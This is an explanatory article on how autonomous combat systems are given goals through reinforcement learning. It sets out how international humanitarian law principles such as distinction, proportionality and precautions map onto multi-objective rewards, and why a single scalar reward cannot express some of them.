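# Multi-objective goals for autonomous systems in combat

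## How is an autonomous combat system given a goal?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Engineers can write the system's rules by hand or train it with reinforcement learning, usually in simulation. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical score, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever raised the score. Training usually uses one score, but combat has several aims, including completing the mission, using no more force than the mission needs, and sparing people who have no part in the fight. An action that serves one aim can damage another. Multi-objective methods keep a separate score for each aim while the system learns.

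### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above is close to that in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense's standing policy on these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses much the same wording. States have never agreed on a definition, so Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) adopted a working one in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Government experts agreed on basic elements in September 2026, as Outlook India reported in *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). According to Anews, a treaty conference in Geneva that November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

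Autonomous weapons differ from others mainly in what triggers them. Bruun and colleagues describe systems that apply force when something in their surroundings matches a preprogrammed target profile, a set of features that sensors and software can recognise. The person who activates such a system may not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when. This does not require AI. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, counts it as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

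A person elsewhere controls a remotely piloted drone and chooses its target, even if software helps with the flying. Many drones in Ukraine fall between remotely piloted and autonomous. An operator designates a target, and software keeps the drone locked on to it through the final seconds after jamming cuts the radio link, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. The Department of Defense classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the individual target or a specific group of targets. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of one model do not, so a drone sent to attack any tank of that model would be autonomous.

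Some software advises a commander but does not release weapons. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank targets for a human to approve. The Israel Defense Forces rejects that description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times article *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

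Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous depends on what it is allowed to do as well as its technical capabilities. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement. Without that requirement, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon system.

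### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. The system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that designers have attached to the result. It then updates its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and continues from the new situation. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes this loop for simulated fighter aircraft. It also explains that the traditional way to give a simulated opponent a policy is to write experts' knowledge into a script, such as a decision tree. In reinforcement learning, designers write the reward instead, and the system learns the policy through training.

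Suppose a simulated aircraft has to reach a point on a map and report what it finds there. The designers give it 100 for the report and take away 1 for every minute in the air. The return is the total reward over one mission, or episode:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward after the first step and r_T the reward after the last. A report after 20 minutes gives a return of 80, and a report after 30 minutes gives 70. Chance affects how a mission goes, so training aims for the policy with the highest average return. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so that a distant reward counts for less than an immediate one.

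The 100 arrives only at the end, while the turn that made it possible may have come early on. Q-learning, a popular method that Gorton and colleagues describe, deals with this by keeping an estimate of the return to expect from each action in each situation, and correcting that estimate a little after every step:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

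α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the aircraft's current estimate for turning north is 60. It turns north, receives a reward of −1 for the minute, and reaches a position where the best available action has an estimate of 75. With γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the estimate for turning north rises to 60 + 0.1 × (−1 + 75 − 60) = 61.4. Over many missions, these updates spread the value of the final report back to the early turns. The learned policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

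The example used a scalar reward, which is a single number given after each step. A vector reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, which stay separate during training. Gorton and colleagues describe a fighter pilot who has to consider resources such as fuel, careful use of sensors to avoid detection, and risk in general. One minute of flight might earn a scalar reward of −4, or a vector reward of (−1, −3, 0) for using a little fuel, emitting a radar signal that an enemy could detect, and adding no danger. With a vector reward, the return is also a list.

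The numbers in either kind of reward are nearly always proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what someone wants. A simulator cannot directly measure whether a strike served a legitimate military purpose, but it can register a hit, measure elapsed time, or count the simulated civilians within some distance of an explosion. When successes are too rare for the system to learn from, designers add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. A bonus for getting nearer to the destination is also a proxy, and it can be a poor one if the direct route is bad.

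### Where people set the goal

The training reward is the earliest point at which developers can set a goal. They choose it long before any particular mission, and it shapes the policy's choices in every situation the system will meet.

Other rules restrict the system's actions at run time. Ordinary software between the policy and the weapon can block certain actions even if the policy selects them. It can enforce a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. It can also require an operator to approve each engagement, if engineers build that requirement into the release mechanism.

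A commander then sets orders and limits for one mission, specifying the area, the time and the kind of target. In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone ranked possible targets, chose one and struck it, within limits that people had drawn on a map (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). People had also set the mission up to engage an armoured engineering vehicle, and a designated pilot stood by as a failsafe (Tom's Hardware, *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*).

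None of these can replace the others. A run-time rule removes options but doesn't change the policy's preferences, so a system that learned to value only speed will take the fastest action still allowed. An order has an effect only if developers included such orders in the policy's training or if separate software turns the order into run-time limits. For example, a commander who tells a drone to "be careful near the school" has not set a goal unless the drone was built to change its behavior in response to those words.

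The American directive mostly concerns run-time rules and commanders' limits. It requires a system to complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that commanders and operators intend. If the system can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive has no provision specifically on rewards, but a substantial change to a system's algorithms can require a new review by senior officials, and retraining on a different reward might well count as such a change.

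The directive's glossary also contains a trade-off between aims. In it, the Department of Defense explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. The glossary gives no figure for "acceptable". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. All of this may change, because in June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

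### What is known about weapons in service

Many fielded systems have no training reward. A weapon that homes in on radar emissions can run entirely on written rules. Other systems use learning only for perception. A model trained on example images recognises objects, and written rules determine what happens next. Scaleout Systems, the Swedish company behind the software in the January test, used a small object-detection model in another demonstration. Training such a model corrects it when it mistakes one object for another, but does not teach it whether hitting a vehicle is worth a risk to the people beside it. The choice of reward matters only where a system learns to make decisions, such as where to go, which target to take first, and when to wait or break off.

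The best-documented recent case appears to involve learned perception. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched one of a group of about six drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The drones had no radio link to the operators. Onboard software chose the final target, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone hit an apartment block instead, and the blast killed three people who had taken shelter nearby. These details come from a New York Times investigation, as reported by Hindustan Times and by The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

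Investigators found cameras in the wreckage but no antennas for reaching an operator. The onboard computer was unencrypted, so they could also read its code, which specified the classes of object that the drone had learned to attack, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. This is good evidence that the drone had learned to recognise objects, though most of it comes from one side in the war. It is not evidence of a learned policy, because a single written rule to attack the best match in view would be enough to make the drone dive at a tank it recognised. If the drone worked that way, people set its goal when they wrote the list of object classes and picked the petrol station.

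Less is known about how the more elaborate systems now in development make decisions. In June 2026, the US Air Force ordered two uncrewed jets into production, both designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, and several companies are competing to supply the autonomy software. Hindustan Times reported that an F-22 pilot had given one of the jets high-level tactical directives in flight, which its onboard software carried out. Such directives leave many choices to the software, so a learned policy would be a natural fit. It is unclear from reports of the flight whether engineers programmed those choices explicitly or trained the software to make them.

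Governments have released little information to fill this gap. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons when DefenseScoop asked about reviews for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming". Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but noted that the Pentagon had not denied doing so. According to *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026), there is no reliable count of drones with autonomous functions in the war in Ukraine, though they reportedly make up a small share of the drones in use.

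It is unclear whether any weapon now in service makes combat decisions with a policy trained on reward. No public example has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none exists. A drone that follows a written rule and one that follows a learned policy could look identical from the ground, and investigators rarely get an unencrypted computer to examine.

### Two aims in conflict

In one hypothetical case, a system's decisions come from reward, and a commander has ordered it to disable a military fuel truck within half an hour. After two minutes, it finds the truck parked beside a bus stop where people are queuing. It can strike at once, or it can follow the truck, which is about to leave, and strike six minutes later on an empty road. In this simplified example, the strike would succeed either way.

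The developers gave the system 100 points for disabling the truck and subtracted 1 for every minute, so striking at once scores 98 and waiting scores 92. Both actions fall within the commander's area and time limit, and no run-time rule forbids either. A policy that has learned to maximise this reward therefore strikes the truck at the bus stop instead of waiting.

A human commander would have to consider the people in the queue, because the law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The developers could have given those people a separate entry in the reward, such as −1 for each bystander within reach of the blast. With five people at the stop, the returns would be (98, −5) for striking at once and (92, 0) for waiting, and neither is better in both entries.

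## What do military necessity and humanity require of a goal?

International humanitarian law gives the commander in that example a fairly clear answer that does not depend on how many points each strike earns. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel and India have not signed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) explains that many of its rules still bind those states as customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as an obligation.

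Bruun and colleagues describe it as well established that humanitarian law applies to humans, not machines. An autonomous weapon system therefore cannot obey or break the Protocol, but the people who plan or decide on an attack can. They need a system whose goal leads it to act as their duties require, and those duties take several logical forms.

### Prohibitions that no gain can offset

Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attackers from making civilians the object of an attack. Neither rule makes an exception for what the attacker would gain, so a strike aimed at a civilian is unlawful even if it would shorten a battle by a week.

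Article 41 protects enemy soldiers who are out of the fight, or *hors de combat*. These are soldiers who are in the opposing side's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

Elsewhere in the Protocol, the drafters wrote exceptions for military need. Article 54 bans the destruction of crops and water supplies that civilians depend on, but a state defending its own territory against invasion may destroy them in areas it controls if "imperative military necessity" requires it. Article 62 has a similar exception to its protection of civil defence work. Articles 41 and 48 and the ban in Article 51 on targeting civilians have no such exception, presumably because the drafters did not want one.

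Unlike a prohibition, a penalty in a reward function can be outweighed by a large enough reward. Suppose developers give a system 100 points for completing its mission and subtract 60 for shooting someone who is surrendering. A policy that shoots and completes the mission scores 40, while a policy that holds fire and fails scores 0. Raising the penalty to 200 makes holding fire score higher, but only until someone assigns a mission worth 300. To reproduce the prohibition, developers have to remove the option of shooting, whatever its score.

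Whether the prohibition applies depends on facts that can change by the minute. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law stresses that both conditions must hold. A house can meet them while soldiers are firing from its windows and no longer meet them an hour after the soldiers leave. Military advantage therefore matters to distinction only in determining whether an object is a lawful target, and cannot justify attacking an unlawful one.

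When attackers are in doubt, the Protocol also requires them to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school or house is not in military use. They must do everything feasible to verify a target, but no article gives a percentage for how sure they must be.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the common treatment of required certainty as a threshold, partly because it does not reflect how armed forces choose targets. An engineer could build in such a threshold by having a system hold fire below, for example, 95 per cent confidence. If Schmitt and Schauss are right, the doubt an attacker may accept would instead vary with the circumstances, possibly including the importance of the target. The ban on attacking civilians would stay absolute, but the mission could influence how sure the attacker must be that someone is not a civilian.

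Autonomy complicates Article 51's ban on attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. Bruun and colleagues found disagreement over whether, when a weapon works from a target profile, a whole class of targets can count as "specific" or the user must have one particular target in mind.

### Comparing harm with advantage

The principle of proportionality allows attackers to harm civilians as a side effect of hitting a lawful target, within limits. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 applies the same test to those who plan an attack, and requires them to cancel or suspend it if they later discover that the harm would be excessive.

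The proportionality comparison applies to each attack separately. Suppose one attack in a mission destroys an ammunition depot and harms nobody, while another destroys an empty lorry and is expected to kill four civilians. Four deaths may well be excessive for an empty lorry, and destroying the depot cannot justify them, even though some commanders might accept four deaths for both targets together. Training, by contrast, raises the average return over whole missions, so a policy can have an excellent average and still carry out some disproportionate attacks. Lawyers may disagree about where one attack ends and the next begins, but the boundaries of a training episode do not settle that question.

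The test also depends on what the attacker reasonably expected before the attack. An attacker who had good reason to expect an empty road has not broken the rule if a bus appears at the last second, while one who expected many deaths for a trivial gain has broken it even if everyone survives by luck. Counting simulated casualties after each explosion measures outcomes, not expectations. The average over many runs will roughly match the expected casualties only if the simulated odds resemble the real ones.

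The Protocol does not fix how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. In one summary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the question as whether the harm outweighs the advantage. But the treaty provides no common unit for comparing the two, and experts dispute whether such judgements can be put into numbers.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as military advantage. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber warfare, reports that most of its experts refused to count preserving the attacker's own forces as military advantage in the situation they were discussing. They would consider it only when asking which precautions are feasible. On their view, developers who give a drone points for its own survival should not let those points offset harm to bystanders.

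### Choosing the less harmful option

An attack can pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful. Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in their choice of means and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental civilian harm. The *Tallinn Manual* says this duty applies whether or not the expected harm is excessive. An ICRC report on an expert meeting likewise treats incidental harm as lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and the expected harm was not excessive. Quéguiner argues that the precautions are binding obligations and not just good practice.

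This rule decides the fuel truck case. A military fuel truck is very likely a lawful target, and a commander might argue that harm to five people at a bus stop would not be excessive if the fuel mattered enough. But the system could wait six minutes, well within the half-hour limit, and strike on an empty road with the same chance of success. If timing counts as part of the method of attack, as it plausibly does, the attacker has to wait. The six points lost by waiting matter only if the delay would also lose something of military value.

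If the truck were about to enter a tunnel, waiting might mean losing it. The ICRC acknowledges that the meaning of "feasible" remains controversial, and that the importance and urgency of destroying a target may affect which precautions are feasible.

Under Article 57(3), when attacking any of several military objectives would bring a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one where an attack is expected to endanger civilians and civilian objects least. For example, if destroying either of two bridges would delay a convoy by about a day, the attacker must choose the one in open country over the one in a town.

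This rule is close to a lexicographic order, a strict ranking in which a lower objective counts only when the higher ones are tied. Here, danger to civilians decides between targets tied on military advantage. But the treaty requires only that the advantage be "similar". Two real targets almost never offer exactly the same advantage, so a system that required an exact tie would hardly ever apply the rule.

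Allowing near-ties in the rule can leave software with no best choice. Suppose three bridges would delay the convoy by 24, 21 and 18 hours, and attacking them would endanger nine, five and one civilians. Developers decide that delays within four hours of each other are similar. Between similar delays, the software ranks the bridge that endangers fewer civilians higher; otherwise, it ranks the longer delay higher. The 21-hour bridge then ranks above the 24-hour bridge, and the 18-hour bridge above the 21-hour bridge, because each endangers fewer civilians. But the 24-hour bridge ranks above the 18-hour bridge, because their delays differ by six hours. The system has no best choice because each bridge ranks below one of the others.

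The law does not have this problem, because Article 57(3) does not require anyone to prefer the larger advantage. Developers could avoid the circle in either of two ways, and the article's text does not settle which is right. They could compare every target with the most advantageous one, which would select the 21-hour bridge, or widen the band to six hours, which would select the 18-hour bridge and endanger four fewer people.

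### Two readings of military necessity

Military necessity is the principle that permits only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose and not otherwise prohibited. It can work both as a licence for a commander to use that force and as a restraint on using more. The British military manual, which Saxon quotes, includes both a right to apply any measures that success requires and the law does not forbid, and a duty to defeat the enemy "with the minimum expenditure of life and resources".

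Under the nineteenth-century German doctrine of *Kriegsraison*, necessity in war overrode the rules of war. Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, identifies the doctrine as the source of the idea that necessity can justify departing from strict legal rules. A tribunal at Nuremberg rejected the doctrine after the Second World War. A reward function has much the same effect as *Kriegsraison* if a large enough mission gain can outweigh every penalty.

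Military necessity is therefore different from mission success. Suppose a system has to stop a convoy from reaching a town, and it earns 10 points for every vehicle it destroys. Destroying the first vehicle on a narrow road stops the convoy, but the system can still raise its score by destroying the others. Military necessity, read as a restraint, does not justify those further strikes, because the system has already achieved its purpose.

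A lawyer who prefers the licence could answer that the other vehicles are military objectives too. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned certain exploding bullets, states agreed that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and destroying more vehicles does that. Whether the extra strikes are necessary then depends on how broadly someone defines the purpose and on what would have happened with less force. A mission-success score records only whether the convoy stopped, so it can't show whether a single warning shot would have been enough.

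The principle of humanity forbids suffering, injury or destruction not needed for a legitimate military purpose. For example, the treaty rule in Article 35(2) bans weapons and methods "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". In *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, Meyrowitz (1994) traces that rule back to the St Petersburg Declaration. Defined this way, humanity forbids much the same things as military necessity does when read as a restraint.

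This makes it misleading to treat necessity and humanity as opposing quantities for a designer to weigh. Schmitt describes a balance between them that states reached through treaties over time, and he worries that outside pressure is shifting it towards humanity. Saxon also sees the law as an attempt at balance, but argues that humans should decide whenever the two principles conflict in a particular case. If Schmitt is right that the rules already contain a balance, then a designer who assigns separate weights to necessity and humanity is adding a second balance that no state has agreed to.

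Under Article 1(2), where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". This rule, known as the Martens Clause, first appeared in a treaty in 1899. Saxon notes that its phrases do not usually make a weapon unlawful by themselves. Still, some of the legal experts whom Bruun and colleagues brought together cited it as a reason to limit how far people may rely on machines. The clause would be hard to turn into a reward, but it means designers cannot assume that a system may do anything they failed to forbid.

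### The necessity argument against lethal machines

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood argues that lethal autonomous weapons would fail the test of military necessity even if they worked extremely well. He accepts their supporters' claim that a machine can process information faster than a soldier, aim better and take more risks. A machine has no life to lose, so it can move closer, risk being hit, and wait for a clearer view when a soldier who hesitated might die.

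Wood then argues that to win, an army has to take enemy soldiers out of the fight, and a soldier too badly wounded to fight is out of it just as a dead one is. The states that signed the St Petersburg Declaration likewise agreed that disabling enemy soldiers is enough. If a machine could disable soldiers as effectively as it could kill them, killing them would add suffering but no military advantage, so designing the machine to kill would breach Article 35(2).

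The argument allows that killing may sometimes be necessary. Wood suggests that the machine could then ask a human for permission, in which case it would no longer be fully autonomous for that decision. A supporter of lethal autonomous weapons therefore has to show both that killing is sometimes necessary and that the machine must be able to decide to kill without human permission.

One objection is that soldiers may lawfully attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, without showing that each death is needed. Wood replies that an attack must still serve a military purpose. He adds that this permission comes from the rules for soldiers, whereas an autonomous weapon must satisfy Article 35(2) because it is a weapon.

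A more damaging reply is that disabling does not work as well as killing. Wounded soldiers can keep firing or return to the fight later, and nobody can fire an explosive missile so that it reliably wounds without killing. Wood concedes that necessity gives no grounds for objecting to killing if it brings a real military advantage. He then argues that the burden of proof is on states, which have a duty to check that a new weapon is lawful and so would have to demonstrate the advantage before using lethal machines. This conclusion is much weaker than the one he set out to defend.

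Article 35(2) may also be the wrong rule for Wood's argument. It bans weapons whose nature is to cause unnecessary suffering, and an ordinary rifle is lawful even though a good shot could often wound instead of killing. W. H. Parks, a weapons-law specialist whom Saxon quotes, points out that necessary suffering is lawful and can include loss of life. A soldier's choice of where to aim is part of how the soldier uses the rifle. Wood has to treat that choice as part of the weapon's nature when software decides where to aim, which many lawyers would not accept.

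The argument therefore probably fails as an account of existing law, but it is more convincing on a narrower point. A soldier's fear of being killed can explain a quick decision to shoot. A machine's designers do not have that excuse, so they have little reason to let the machine kill to protect itself.

### The rules as forms of goal

The ICRC presents the rules as a series of requirements. Attackers must use only permitted weapons and tactics, target only lawful targets, avoid excessive incidental harm, and take all feasible precautions. A system with a goal built on this pattern would first remove the forbidden options, then the attacks with excessive expected incidental harm, and only then choose among the rest.

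The table matches each principle to a form of this kind. The matching is an interpretation, since the Protocol's drafters were writing duties for people and did not use these categories. Many lawyers would object that the table separates the forms too sharply, because judgements about military advantage also affect what counts as a target and which precautions are feasible. The last column lists more specific disputes.

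| Principle | What it requires | Form it suggests | Where lawyers would contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives | Prohibition | How certain the attacker must be, and whether a class of targets is specific enough |
| Protection of those out of the fight (Article 41) | Do not attack people who have surrendered, are captive, or are helpless from wounds or sickness | Prohibition | When an attacker should have recognised that someone was out of the fight |
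| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Do not attack if expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated advantage | Comparison, made for each attack | What counts as advantage, and where one attack ends |
| Precautions (Article 57(2)) | Avoid or minimise incidental civilian harm as far as feasible | Ranked choice among lawful ways to attack | What is feasible, and how far urgency can excuse an attacker |
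| Choice of target (Article 57(3)) | Between targets of similar military advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least | Ranked choice | How close two advantages must be to count as similar |
| Military necessity | Use no more force than a legitimate military purpose needs | Limit that moves with the purpose | Whether it restrains attackers beyond the specific rules, and how broadly to define the purpose |
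| Humanity (Article 35(2) for weapons) | Cause no suffering that the purpose does not need | Limit that moves with the purpose | Whether a weapon's nature includes the choices its software makes |
| Martens Clause (Article 1(2)) | Respect custom, humanity and public conscience where no treaty rule applies | None of these forms | Whether it can make a weapon unlawful by itself |

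## When does a single reward fail?

A single reward can account for several aims. In the fuel truck case, developers could subtract a fixed number of points for each bystander within reach of the blast. At 1 point per bystander, striking at once scores 93 and waiting scores 92, so the system strikes at the bus stop. At 2 points, striking at once scores 88, so the system waits. Any penalty above 1.2 points per bystander makes the system wait, which is probably what the law requires.

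In linear weighting, developers multiply each objective by a fixed weight and add the results to get a single reward. Researchers disagree about how many goals this method can capture, and about whether a better-designed single reward could capture the rest.

### The case for one number

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the most ambitious case for a single reward. Its hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities, from perception to language, can arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. The paper distinguishes this from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can represent every goal. The older hypothesis matters more for weapons, because their developers want particular conduct, not general intelligence. On this point, the paper claims only that a scalar reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations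 of objectives, trade-offs over time and aversion to risk.

The best example for those who argue that a single reward is enough is AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind trained to play Go. It received a reward of 0 until the final move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. DeepMind didn't specify how much territory was worth compared with influence, or attack compared with defence. AlphaZero learned to balance them because the balance affected whether it won.

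Much of what a fighter pilot weighs, such as fuel and concealment, matters to a commander mainly because an aircraft that runs out of fuel or shows up on enemy radar tends to fail its mission. A reward for mission success alone could teach a system to manage both, perhaps better than a reward that combines them using weights developers had guessed.

A single reward for winning works in Go because sacrificing stones costs a player nothing if the game ends in a win. An attacker, however, has a duty to protect civilians even when doing so does nothing for the mission. A system rewarded for the mission alone would learn to spare them only when that happened to help. Developers therefore have to include civilian protection in the reward and decide how to combine it with the mission.

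Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a special case, and argue that solutions to special cases do not usually generalise. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that scalar reward is the special case. It is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists of any length can handle it too. Combining several rewards into one number loses information. A minute of flight that scores −4 may have used a lot of fuel, or a little fuel and a lot of radar. They also object on mathematical grounds that linear weighting can miss some good compromises altogether, and that no scalar can represent a strict ranking of aims.

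Defenders of a single reward can also point to evolution, which favours only reproduction yet produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. An artificial system might likewise develop several internal objectives while maximising one reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in the preprint of *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that this could happen but think it more practical for designers to specify the objectives directly. That seems right for a weapon, because any internal objective that emerged would serve the reward that developers had written, and so would protect civilians only as far as that reward did.

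### A compromise that no weighting selects

Suppose a system can learn one of three policies. Each policy gets a score from 0 to 10 for completing missions and another for protecting civilians, and it gets the same scores on every mission. Policy A scores (10, 0), policy B scores (4, 4) and policy C scores (0, 10). Switching between any two policies raises one score and lowers the other, so all three are on the Pareto front.

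Let w be the weight on the mission and 1 − w the weight on protection. The weighted scores are:

A: 10w

B: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

C: 10(1 − w)

Whatever the weights, the scores of A and C add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more and B never wins. On a graph with the mission on one axis and protection on the other, B lies below the straight line from A to C, in a concave part of the front. If B scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line and equal weights would select it.

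The system learns A at w = 0.51 and C at w = 0.49. A developer adjusting the weights to find a compromise would see the behaviour flip from one extreme to the other, and might wrongly conclude that no compromise existed.

Designers commonly set rewards by trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how they assign rewards and penalties, train the system, look at what it does, and change the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Much of this is guesswork, because doubling the reward for an outcome doesn't necessarily produce twice as much of it.

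In one industrial example, engineers wanted a type of clutch to engage both quickly and smoothly. One study used a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining the two aims, and some produced better controllers. The original reward was therefore not the best available, though a different single reward might have worked just as well as those combinations.

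The loss from linear weighting depends on the shape of the trade-off. Hayes and colleagues accept that the loss may be minor in some domains. The shape of military trade-offs cannot be derived from the algebra.

A prohibition also changes the result. Suppose a protection score of 0 means that A carries out attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive, so the developers remove A from the options. B then beats C for any w above 0.6. Linear weighting failed with all three policies partly because it had to rule out an unacceptable policy as well as trade off the objectives.

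### Averages and single missions

A system could also reach a compromise by alternating between the extremes. Suppose it tosses a coin before each mission and follows A on heads and C on tails. Over many missions it averages (5, 5), which beats B on both objectives. But no single mission scores (5, 5), because the system protects nobody in half of them and achieves nothing in the other half.

Whether the coin toss is better than B depends on when someone applies the utility function, the rule that says how good a combination of results is. Take a utility function u that counts only the lower of the two scores, so that success at one aim cannot make up for failure at the other. Let G be the list of returns from one mission, and let E stand for the average over many missions. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out two criteria, which in this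 notation are:

scalarised expected return = u(E[G])

expected scalarised return = E[u(G)]

The scalarised expected return averages each objective over all missions and then applies u. The coin toss averages (5, 5), so it gets 5, while B gets 4. The expected scalarised return applies u to each mission separately and then averages the results. In every coin-toss mission the lower of the two scores is 0, so the coin toss gets 0 and B still gets 4.

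| Policy | Average scores | Equal weights | Scalarised expected return (lower of the two averages) | Expected scalarised return (average of each mission's lower score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The scalarised expected return averages each objective over many episodes and then combines the averages, while the expected scalarised return combines the objectives within each episode and then averages the results. The two always agree under linear weighting and can differ only when the utility function is non-linear. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues recommend the scalarised expected return when people care about the average over many episodes, and the expected scalarised return when they care about how each episode turns out.

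In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a daily commuter might be content to balance cost against comfort over many journeys. But a patient gets the benefit or harm of one treatment, and would probably object to a doctor who picked medicines at random, even if the average result across all patients was excellent.

Civilians in a war are in the same position as the patient, because proportionality applies to each attack separately. The coin toss does not change this, because once it has come up heads, the commander knows that the system will follow A and has to judge the attack on that basis. The expected scalarised return therefore fits the law better.

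The criterion does not exactly match the legal test. A mission can contain several attacks, so developers would have to apply the utility function to each attack rather than once per mission. The criterion also scores outcomes, whereas the legal test depends on expectations. A closer match would average over what the attacker could not know about a single attack, but never across attacks.

### What a scalar reward cannot express

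The coin toss is also a short route into a general result. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied rewards that are Markovian, meaning that each one depends only on the current situation and the action taken there, not on anything earlier. They define a task as a ranking of every possible policy, based on its average return on each objective. They prove that a scalar Markovian reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking comes from a linear weighting:

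R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_k R_k(s, a)

where R₁(s, a) to R_k(s, a) are the rewards on the k objectives for taking action a in situation s.

If we rank policies by the lower of their two averages, A and C tie on 0, and the coin toss beats both with 5. Suppose a scalar reward gives A an average return of x and C an average return of y. The coin toss follows each of them half the time, so its average return is (x + y)/2. That cannot be higher than both x and y, so no scalar reward can rank the coin toss above both A and C.

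The full proof uses the same idea. Any policy takes each action in each situation with some frequency. Multiplying each frequency by the matching reward and adding the results gives the policy's average return, both for the scalar reward and for each objective. If the ranking of policies depends only on their average returns for the objectives, the scalar return has to be a weighted sum of those averages. Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that, under similar assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

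The theorem shows that a scalar Markovian reward cannot reproduce several of the rankings that the legal rules suggest: a lexicographic order, a ranking that maximises one objective only after another has reached a set level, and a ranking by the worst-scoring objective. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a limit that every policy already meets.

A second theorem in the same paper concerns risk. Someone might prefer a policy that reliably returns 5 to one that returns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists express this preference with a utility function that rises less with each further point. If the function is a square root, the reliable policy is worth about 2.2 and the gamble about 1.7. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can have a return that equals such a function of another reward's return for every possible sequence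 of events. Their proof covers discount factors of 0.5 or more, which include nearly all practical cases.

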